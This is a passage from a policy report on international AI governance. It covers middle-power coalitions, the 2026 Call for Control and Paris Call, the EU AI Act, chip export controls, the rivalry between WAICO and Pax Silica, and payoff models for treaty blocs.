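The attacks may have set back Iran's programme, but they also gave its politicians a simple argument for leaving the treaty: North Korea left, built nuclear weapons and has not suffered such attacks, while Iran was attacked as a member. If an AI agreement allowed attacks on members, they would need to see that accepting inspectors made an attack much less likely.

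### Taiwan

Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it probably could not become a party to the draft. Read literally, Article I would then forbid Taiwan from owning the chip factories the agreement depends on, and Article VI would by default stop members from selling it the machines needed to keep those factories running.

Scher and colleagues propose copying Taiwan's position under the NPT. Taiwan says it follows the treaty's principles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its nuclear sites under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. (Scher and colleagues say Taiwan never signed the NPT, but the government in Taipei signed and ratified it before losing China's seat at the UN in 1971.) The arrangement has lasted half a century. Taiwan nevertheless worked secretly towards a nuclear weapon, and the United States made it stop, most recently in 1988.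 Taiwan's dependence on American protection probably did as much as the inspections to keep it from getting a bomb.

Taiwan can also enforce rules it had no part in making. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwanese authorities have accused nine people of illegally exporting 130 servers with advanced Nvidia chips, which were supposedly going to Japan. Seventy-four of the servers reached China.

An AI agreement led by China would raise problems that the nuclear arrangement avoids. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so it might say that its signature already covered the island and that it should oversee the factories there. Taiwan would fear that Chinese inspectors would steal its technology or strengthen Beijing's claim to the island. Article XII is even more dangerous, because China could use it to accuse a Taiwanese company of helping a forbidden project and seize its equipment. The ban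 on annexing territory might not restrain China, since it considers Taiwan its own, and China could block the Executive Council from ruling against it.

Some existing organisations include Taiwan without settling whether it is a state. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory" and takes part in a Pacific fisheries commission as a "fishing entity". China is a member of both. An AI agreement could create a similar category for places that make chips, with duties and rights close to those of a party. China might block this, as it has blocked Taiwan from observing the World Health Organization's annual assembly since 2017. Even if China agreed, the agreement would need to name neutral inspectors for Taiwan's factories and rule out any use of Article XII against Taiwan without its consent.

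## Agreements made without the United States and China

Most proposals for a treaty on frontier AI need the United States and China as members. If both refuse, other governments can still make an agreement among themselves. It could change how its own members behave, which requires nobody else's consent. It could change what people everywhere consider acceptable, so that outsiders damage their reputations by carrying on as before. Or it could pressure the United States and China into responding. Two weapons treaties that the leading military powers rejected suggest how likely each result is.

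### The landmine ban

In the 1990s, anti-personnel mines killed or injured many thousands of people a year, most of them civilians. Talks at the United Nations required consensus and produced only weak restrictions, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban separately. In December 1997, 122 states signed the Ottawa Convention, which forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines and allows no reservations. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined.

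Under the convention, members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. It also seems to have influenced some countries that have not joined. The number of countries making mines fell from more than fifty to about a dozen, and in 2014 the United States promised not to use them outside the Korean peninsula. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013.

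Some of this progress has since been reversed. Wars in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine pushed mine casualties above 6,000 in 2024. Trump dropped the American promise to limit the use of mines in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the convention, and all five had left by late February 2026. They argued that they could not give up a defensive weapon that Russia, their neighbour, was free to use. Finland had joined only in 2012 and had then destroyed about a million mines. Ukraine could not leave because, under the convention, a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. It instead announced that it was suspending the convention, although the text does not provide for suspension.

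A middle power that promised not to build superintelligence would have less reason to leave than Finland did, because it probably could not build it anyway. For the same reason, its promise would make little difference by itself.

### The nuclear ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons grew out of frustration with the unequal bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In July 2017, 122 states voted for a text that bans making, possessing, hosting or threatening to use nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks. The treaty took effect in January 2021, and 74 states had joined by the autumn of 2025. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined.

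The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons required little new from its members, because nearly all of them had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On the day it was adopted in 2017, the United States, Britain and France said they never intended to join. China's arsenal has roughly doubled since then, to about 600 warheads.

Supporters reply that a treaty of this kind works slowly, by making the weapons shameful. They can point to the Dutch pension fund ABP, which decided in January 2018 to sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. They can also point to the Group of Twenty (G20), whose leaders declared in 2022 that using or threatening to use such weapons was "inadmissible". Russia, China and the United States all accepted that wording. But Russia had been making nuclear threats over Ukraine for months, which would have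 alarmed the other leaders even without the treaty.

The landmine ban probably influenced countries outside it more than the nuclear weapons ban has, because armies had other ways to defend a border. Nuclear-armed governments believe nothing can replace their weapons. The US and Chinese governments seem to think of frontier AI in much the same way, and their countries' companies also expect to make a lot of money from it, so disapproval alone is unlikely to stop them.

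### A coalition against superintelligence

In late 2025, Alex Amadori and co-authors proposed a binding agreement through which middle powers would do much more than disapprove. Their plan runs as follows:

1. A middle power can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop one alone. By default it will side with the United States or China and hope that its ally wins and then respects its independence. Amadori and co-authors call this the "Vassal's Wager".
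2. The wager fails if the winner dominates its allies, or if the ally loses control of its AI and everyone dies. Most middle powers would therefore be better off if nobody built superintelligence, their own ally included.
3. Middle powers sign an agreement that takes effect once its members have at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Until then, no member has to confront a superpower.
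4. Members then stop selling AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services.
5. If an outsider's research crosses a red line written into the agreement, every member applies the same penalty at the same time. The penalties rise from tighter export controls through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation.
6. Each new member makes staying out more expensive. Eventually either superpower could isolate the other by joining, and both accept inspections like those in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

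In extreme cases, members could also claim a right to defend themselves against dangerous research as if it were an armed attack. This claim has the same legal weakness as the military clause in the draft by Scher and colleagues. It also has a practical weakness, because the likely targets are in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons.

The European Union and India together have roughly 21% of world output and 23% of world population, which would be enough to meet both starting conditions. Neither condition measures control over AI, so members could meet both without making any of the equipment that American and Chinese developers need. Their sanctions would then work only through ordinary trade.

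Economic pressure of this kind is the club model with much heavier penalties, which would have to be heavy to work. In Aarne and Petrie's model, if winning were worth 1.5 times as much to the leader as the treaty, a penalty of just over 8% of the treaty's value would be enough. If winning were worth five times as much, the penalty would have to exceed 2.6 times the treaty's value. Amadori and co-authors accept that timing is critical for this reason. Once the superpowers believe superintelligence is close, even total isolation may not deter them.

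### Pressing members one at a time

A reader of the proposal objected that the United States has many ways to punish middle powers separately. China has its own ways of doing this. Members are supposed to share the burden of retaliation, but Washington could offer each government a private deal that makes leaving early attractive.

Suppose that a coalition has twenty members, that success is worth 1 to each, and that each member punished by the United States loses 3. If the United States punishes one member, the twenty can share the loss at 0.15 each and carry on. They can still do so if it punishes six, when each member's share is 0.9, but with seven the share rises to 1.05, which is more than success is worth. The United States might not have to punish anyone, because it needn't carry out a threat if the target gives in.

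Outside AI, the United States has pressured other governments not to adopt an international measure. In October 2025, governments at the International Maritime Organization were about to adopt a charge on greenhouse gas emissions from ships. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees. Governments then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Greece and Cyprus abstained, breaking with the rest of the European Union.

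One of the proposal's authors called the objection a good point and said there had not been time to address it in the first version. The author suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, but thought the real answer was for leaders to believe that, even in the best case, an American superintelligence would in effect dismantle their state. Their governments would then be hard to tempt.

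The penalties would discourage cautious governments from joining, so the plan depends on conviction, which few governments seem to have so far. Poland and the Baltic states, for example, fear Russia far more than they fear an American AI, and they rely on American soldiers to deter Russia.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The statement that middle powers actually made in 2026 was much milder. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September, at the start of the UN General Assembly's annual debate. Twenty-two leaders signed it, representing twenty countries (Finland's president and prime minister both signed) and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya,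 South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

They asked companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

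Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that the text is not binding, creates no agency, defines no thresholds and sets up no testing system. The word "mandatory" is also odd in a request to companies, because only governments can make tests mandatory, and the signers did not promise to pass any laws.

Some of this vagueness was deliberate. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that Stubb told Politico he would personally like a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. But he left its form open to avoid losing governments that distrust the UN. The organisers also decided not to ask for a slowdown or pause, which Stubb hoped would help bring in the United States and China. He argued that some safeguards would serve both countries' interests.

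Trump responded the next day by telling the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). His rejection is probably weak evidence of how Washington would react to real pressure, since the Call applied none.

Several important middle powers were also missing. France, Italy and Poland did not sign, though the Commission's president did. According to the Tribune, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India also stayed out. India has also kept its distance from China's World AI Cooperation Organization, but it has joined Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative. By a rough calculation from 2025 figures, the twenty signing countries have about 15% of world output and 6% of world population. Even if they were all willing to accept the rest of Amadori's plan, they would not meet either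 of its starting conditions. Adding India would still leave them slightly short on output.

The Call has more support outside Europe and North America than many texts on AI safety. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote that cross-border risks need international safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The text also includes a promise to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap" in access to AI's benefits, which may matter more to Kenya than anything in it about thresholds.

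### The Paris Call

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, in person and by video, to agree on a declaration that both governments and companies could sign. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain), ten companies and four research or advocacy groups.

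The list of countries is not quite certain. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Leaders of all three attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), and the declaration is open to new signers, so they may have joined late. But that evening Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, still counted six countries.

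Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical cooperation but stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways.

| | Call for Control (September 2026) | Paris Call (November 2026) |
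|---|---|---|
| Governments | 20 countries and the European Commission | Six countries, or nine on the Dutch list |
| Companies | None | Ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI |
| Testing | Asks companies for mandatory tests before release | Companies support outside testing "where appropriate" |
| Incidents | Asks governments to share reports | Signers will align their definitions and explore a mechanism |
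| New institution | UN members should explore one | None |
| Limits on training | None | None |

The governments and companies promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to put the non-sensitive results in a public repository. Developers said they would disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This coverage before release goes further than the Council of Europe's convention, which mostly exempts models at that stage. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised that the law should settle who pays for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

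The declaration has no timetable, no penalties and no agreed level of risk at which a developer must stop. Governments have published different versions of the text. The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian version leaves the word out. None of these versions explains how verification would work.

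Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the declaration's contents but thought it would never work without regulators to follow up, "because it hasn't worked before" (Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

### What company signatures add

Of the ten companies, only Mistral and Cohere are based in countries that appear on both lists of signers. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are based in the United States, so by signing they extend the declaration to laboratories that no signing government controls.

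The declaration could affect how companies behave. A testing institute in Canada or France can now cite OpenAI's promise when it asks for access to a model, and employees can cite the declaration inside the company. American consumer protection law forbids companies to mislead customers, so if a company promised to disclose known risks and then hid them, a regulator could in principle use the promise against it. Governments can also write the promises into contracts, which courts enforce. Canada, for example, could make its announced $1.6 billion investment in Cohere conditional on independent testing.

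But a signature does not bind a company's rivals. If an outside test delayed an OpenAI model by two months, Google could release its own in the meantime. A company must also obey its home government's orders, even when they conflict with the declaration. If Washington classified an incident, Anthropic could not report it to Paris. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also doubted how effective the commitments could be without the two leading countries and companies such as Google and Meta.

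AI companies had already made joint commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which weakens the French presidency's claim that the declaration was the first to bring such commitments together for a coordinated international response. In Seoul, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The companies chose their own limits, and nobody could make them comply, but their promises were broader and more demanding than those made in Paris.

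### Access to the European market

The European Union's AI Act goes further than a declaration because it binds any company that offers a model in the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a model off the market.

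In 2025 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the EU's code of practice, which explains how to comply with its AI Act. Meta refused, but the Act applies to it anyway. The contrast with Paris, where Google did not sign, is the best argument for making rules a condition of market access. A developer that tests a model for Europe also has little reason to ignore the results when it sells the same model in Brazil, so European rules can improve safety in countries that had no part in making them.

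The fines are large enough to make testing worthwhile, but probably not large enough to stop a race. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $6 billion. It spent around $70 billion that year on data centres and other capital projects. A company that expected superintelligence to be worth trillions could pay the fine, or leave Europe and give up its revenue there.

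The European law's influence also depends on companies wanting to sell in Europe. It generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so an American laboratory could train a dangerous model and use it only for its own research without breaking it. Chinese developers that give away their model weights have less European revenue to lose.

The United States can also retaliate. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened restrictions on European service companies, naming SAP, Spotify and Mistral among others, unless the EU changed how it treated American technology companies. The EU negotiates trade as a single bloc, which makes its members harder to divide, but German exporters have more to lose from American tariffs than most others in the bloc.

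### Chipmaking equipment

The Netherlands, which signed both 2026 texts, has more control over frontier AI through technology than any fine could give it, because Dutch law requires licences to export ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with mirrors and lasers, respectively. Japanese companies dominate the light-sensitive chemicals used with the machines, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory.

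If these countries refused to supply anyone building superintelligence, they could hurt both the United States and China. A ban on new machines would work slowly at first, because existing factories would keep running. Withholding spare parts and engineers would work faster, since the machines need constant maintenance.

A Dutch embargo on chipmaking machines would face two serious difficulties. Most of the machines that matter for American AI are in Taiwan and South Korea, so the embargo would hit those economies first, along with every phone and car maker that needs advanced chips. ASML also makes the light sources for its best machines in San Diego, so the United States could respond by cutting off the light sources, and ASML could not build new machines for anyone.

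Up to now, pressure over chips has mostly come from the United States and China. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell one of its most advanced machines to a Chinese customer, but it let the licence lapse in 2019 after American pressure, and ASML never shipped the machine. China put pressure on the Netherlands after the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen, in September 2025. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, European carmakers began to run short of chips, and about seven weeks later the Dutch government suspended its order.

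A Dutch threat of an embargo would be more believable if Germany, Japan and South Korea joined it, because the United States and China could not punish all four countries without damaging their own supply of chips. The other three might join to demand something limited, such as outside testing, which would cost American companies far less than a long embargo. A joint demand to stop building superintelligence is much harder to imagine, since all four countries depend on the United States for their defence.

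## When separate agreements become rival blocs

Governments signed at least four new international texts on AI in the second half of 2026. Two were the Call for Control and the Paris Call. China also founded an organisation in Shanghai in July, and the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains in November. *Fragmentation*, where the rules on one subject are split among several agreements with different members, is common in international law and often does little harm.

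### How to recognise a rival bloc

Separate agreements may simply cover different issues. The Council of Europe's convention mainly protects people from harmful uses of AI, and the Paris Call mainly concerns how developers test frontier models. A country can follow both without contradiction.

Agreements may also do similar work and share many members. Officials then repeat themselves at several meetings, which is a burden for countries with few diplomats. But the shared members can carry ideas between the groups and have a reason to keep the rules compatible.

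A *rival bloc* is a group of states whose agreement disadvantages the members of another group, by design or in practice. Almost every government describes its own group as open, so a better test than speeches is whether a state that joins one group loses its membership or vote in another, or loses access to things it could otherwise buy or use there, such as chips, models and foreign markets. The loss must result from joining, so the test excludes a country that loses access to chips because smugglers use its ports.

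Czechoslovakia faced a true rival bloc in July 1947. It accepted an invitation to talks on American aid under the Marshall Plan, then withdrew within days because Stalin told its leaders that taking part would be a hostile act. Britain had much less difficulty in 2015, when it joined the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank over American objections. Britain kept its seat at the World Bank, and the two banks have since financed projects together.

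### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The total later reached 38.

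Unlike the year's other three texts, the agreement is a treaty, but it mainly sets up an organisation rather than restraining its members. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes three priorities: helping developing countries build their AI skills and technology, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the United Nations. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) adds harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source software. Neither account mentions a limit on training, a test that models must pass, or inspectors. WAICO therefore seems very shallow as an agreement on frontier AI.

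The organisation's benefits are more concrete. Xi Jinping has promised developing countries training courses, regional cooperation centres and an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. The organisation is open to any state, and its Council can admit non-members as observers.

Although China is the organisation's dominant member, the Council's voting procedure is surprisingly equal and gives it no veto. According to Magliveras (2026), two-thirds of the members must be present for the Council to act, and they decide by consensus or, if that proves impossible, by two-thirds of those voting. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend and 14 could carry a decision. (Magliveras gives 13, which is just short of two-thirds of 20.)

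But the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. With three members, two could hold a meeting and take decisions for the whole organisation. China's legislature was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and Russia's government accepted it around 18 November, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. China and Russia could therefore settle many early questions before Brazil or Kenya has a vote.

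It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* dates both the agreement and the Russian decree accepting it to 26 November, and may conflate the two. WAICO has nevertheless held a first summit in Beijing. Iranian officials there asked for affordable access to computing power and models for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

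China mostly describes outsiders in welcoming terms. Sources of the Brussels outlet Rapporteur say Beijing has invited the European Union to join WAICO, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. But the day after the signing, Xi warned against "overstretching" the idea of national security in AI, which The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* interpreted as a rebuke to Washington. A Chinese research institute went further and contrasted an inclusive path through WAICO with an American path of export controls and exclusive groups, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*.

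Experts disagree about what China's World AI Cooperation Organization is for. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argues that China is building a parallel institution to make state control of information seem normal. He thinks it could succeed without replacing any existing body, because training officials and setting technical standards gradually shapes what governments regard as good practice. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, sees the organisation mostly as a new framework for work China already did with individual countries. She expects Chinese standards to spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents.

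Blablová's reading fits the evidence better so far, since WAICO has announced courses and centres but no rules. Caster's concern is about the longer term, and it would become much more serious if WAICO adopted its own standard for what counts as a safe model. Even with its own standard, WAICO would do some good for safety if it got Chinese developers to test more carefully, since Blablová notes that some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into harmful answers than comparable Western ones.

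### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI, from raw materials to data centres. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. On 15 November 2026 the State Department announced that ten participants had signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. According to VOA (2026), the signers were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

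Both texts are political declarations. In the San Francisco text, the signers call for coordinated action against economic coercion and supply disruptions, and promise to work together to stop theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. They also want to protect the ports, power grids and computer networks that the supply chains rely on. Keeping these promises would take effort from governments, particularly those whose companies profit from reselling chips, but the declaration sets no quotas or deadlines for judging whether a government has kept them.

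Pax Silica's benefits are vaguer than WAICO's. Members can hope for American investment, better treatment when they apply for chips, and help if China cuts off a vital mineral, but VOA's account of the declaration mentions no guarantee of any of these. Pax Silica is also less open than WAICO, which any state may apply to join. In practice, the United States has chosen Pax Silica's participants for what they can contribute, such as Japanese materials or Emirati money and electricity.

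When Pax Silica began, the State Department said it aimed to reduce "coercive dependencies" and was not meant to isolate any country. The San Francisco Declaration still brings China to mind, because China processes most of the world's rare earths and has restricted their export. Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, responded that China opposed dividing countries by ideology or forming closed, exclusive groups.

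The texts of WAICO and Pax Silica do not obviously conflict, because WAICO spreads AI and Pax Silica protects the equipment used to make it. Conflict could arise when members carry out the agreements. If WAICO created a shared computing centre with American chips and gave Iranian or Russian researchers time on it, the host would violate American export rules, and a host that belonged to Pax Silica would also break its promise to protect the technology.

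### Countries in more than one group

The table shows some of the countries in each group. The Pax Silica column covers only the San Francisco Declaration.

| | WAICO | Pax Silica | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that signed | 38 | 10 | 20 | 6, or 9 on the Dutch list |
| China, Russia | Yes | No | No | No |
| United States, India | No | Yes | No | No |
| Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa | Yes | No | Yes | No |
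| Australia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Britain, Japan | No | Yes | No | Only on the Dutch list |

WAICO has by far the most members. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that WAICO's first 37 signatories cover nearly half the world's land and people, though standard figures put both shares closer to two-fifths. Pax Silica is well ahead in capability, which is another measure of breadth. Its members include the leading AI power, the makers of most of the world's fast memory and several rich investors. But neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed the San Francisco Declaration, and without them no group controls the supply of advanced chips.

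No country signed both the WAICO agreement and the San Francisco Declaration. WAICO's membership does seem to follow the geopolitical divisions in AI governance, as India's World argues, but the lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it looks that countries were forced to choose between the two agreements. If the United States had picked its nine partners at random from the other UN members, it would still have had about a one in eight chance of picking no WAICO signatories. Alliances explain much of the remaining separation. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain would probably have stayed out of an organisation in Shanghai even without Pax Silica.

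India's reasons were also partly its own. Ludovika's *WAICO emerges* (2026) suggests that India stayed out because its officials look to European rules as a model and because Pakistan had joined. Pakistan had used Chinese weapons in its latest fighting with India.

Kazakhstan shows how far a country can go in maintaining ties with several partners. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in world AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Two months later, Kazakhstan joined Germany, Canada and Australia in signing the Call for Control. In late 2025, it also announced a plan to buy up to $2 billion of Nvidia chips, which requires US permission. If the United States refused permission and cited WAICO as the reason, that would be the clearest sign yet of a rival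 bloc.

Other countries have also joined WAICO without leaving other agreements or groups. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024, according to Data Phoenix, and WAICO's agreement in 2026. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia signed in Shanghai while belonging to the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France started and which includes the United States. On the other side, Singapore and the Emirates have kept similar ties by signing both the Call for Control and the San Francisco Declaration.

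The European Union could soon provide a harder case. It has joined Pax Silica, according to Zerkalo.az, although it is not among the ten signers of the San Francisco Declaration. China evidently did not see that membership as a reason to withhold an invitation to WAICO. If the EU accepted and the United States then removed it from Pax Silica, the United States would be the one running an exclusive bloc. The EU seems likely to decline anyway, because its AI Act is far stricter than anything WAICO has proposed.

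### American chips in third countries

On 16 November, the day after the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, the US Commerce Department announced a rule that made it harder for Singapore to buy American chips. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, exporters now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on 19 November, while Trump was meeting Xi in Shenzhen.

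The department's purpose was to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres, as Alibaba did through the Singaporean company Megaspeed. The choice of the five countries fits that purpose much better than it fits an attempt to punish WAICO's members. Three of the five signed the WAICO agreement, but Singapore is a founding partner of Pax Silica and Thailand belongs to neither group. Kenya, Serbia and South Africa also signed in Shanghai, and the rule as CNA describes it does not cover them.

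Older American rules show the same pattern. Since October 2023 the United States has required licences to export such chips to several dozen countries where it fears diversion. The countries included Kazakhstan and Vietnam, which later signed the WAICO agreement, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which later joined Pax Silica.

The rule is therefore poor evidence that joining WAICO makes a country lose access to chips. It is better evidence that joining Pax Silica does not secure access, since Singapore is a member and received no exemption. The exemption for American companies may irritate partners even more, because Amazon or Microsoft can fill a data centre in Singapore with chips without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor has to apply for one.

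Relations with Washington seem to matter more than membership of any AI group. The United States relaxed its chip restrictions on the United Arab Emirates after the country supported it in the conflict with Iran, according to *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. A government that wants chips could reasonably conclude that military help counts for more than signing a declaration about supply chains.

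A licence requirement still gives officials much discretion. They could approve Singapore's applications in a week and leave Malaysia's unanswered for a year, and the record of approvals would then be much better evidence of how they treat each country than the list of countries. American diplomats could also privately warn governments against joining WAICO, and outsiders would not know how many had heeded the warning.

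The rule may also have made cooperation with China harder. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, because Chinese officials saw an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom to talk to.

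### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own controls in a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some that concern models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers abroad, but could still let foreigners use it through a website or an app. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register such exports in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

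The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or scientific papers. This largely protects WAICO members' access to what they most want from China, since most of the popular downloadable models are Chinese. But it protects non-members' access equally. A start-up in Texas can download Kimi K3.1 Pro as easily as a ministry in Zambia, so access to these models gives no country a reason to join WAICO.

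That could change if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models. In CEIAS's collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero argues that China wants open-weight models to become the world's default, but that companies earn very little from them because anybody can run a copy. A company under pressure to make money might keep its next model closed. The commerce ministry would then decide which countries could host it, and it could favour WAICO's members without changing the organisation's agreement.

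Neither the US nor China yet bases its export controls on membership of WAICO or Pax Silica. Both could start quite quickly, because their officials grant licences case by case and would not need a new law to treat friends and rivals differently. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and one analyst told CNA that Beijing would probably treat it as a red line.

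### If the outsiders retaliate

Trade penalties work less well when outsiders can retaliate. In the example of twenty states, each member of a treaty with *k* members gets *k* − 3.5, and each outsider gets *k* minus a penalty of 0.25 for every member. An outsider breaks even by joining when the treaty already has ten members.

Now suppose that the outsiders form a bloc and impose the same penalty in return, so that each treaty member loses 0.25 for every state in the bloc. If an outsider joins, the treaty has *k* + 1 members and the bloc has 19 − *k*. The state that joined gets

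(*k* + 1) − 3.5 − 0.25(19 − *k*) = 1.25*k* − 7.25.

If it stays outside it still gets 0.75*k*. The two are equal when 0.5*k* = 7.25, so *k* = 14.5.

A treaty with ten members was previously about to grow, but now an outsider would get a payoff of 7.5 by staying in the rival bloc and only 5.25 by joining the treaty. If the treaty had fourteen members, the outsider would still do better by staying out, with 10.5 instead of 10.25. If it had fifteen, the outsider would join, because it would get 11.5 inside the treaty and 11.25 outside.

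The treaty is also harder to sustain. In a treaty of fifteen facing a bloc of five, each member gets 10.25. A member that left and stayed neutral would face the treaty's penalty instead of the bloc's and get 10.5. Five states that retaliate together could therefore break up a treaty that three-quarters of the world had joined.

The penalties also waste the most when the world is evenly divided. When *k* states face the other 20 − *k*, the two sides lose a total of 0.5*k*(20 − *k*), which is 32 when four states face sixteen and 50 when ten face ten. Without penalties, restraint by ten states would be worth 165 to the world, so the penalties in an even split cancel almost a third of that benefit.

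The bloc would undo much of this if it did not retaliate against members that joined the treaty while staying in the bloc. The break-even point would then return to ten. States with ties to both groups, such as Kazakhstan, may therefore be more useful to a future treaty than one would expect from their technology.

The model assumes that countries can impose penalties without harming themselves, which makes retaliation look easier than it is. Governments still retaliate. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and the next month China announced broad controls on rare earths. The two then shelved these measures in a truce that now lasts until 10 January 2027. China, unlike most countries outside the Montreal Protocol in its early years, can hurt the members of an agreement that tries to isolate it.

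### One institution or several

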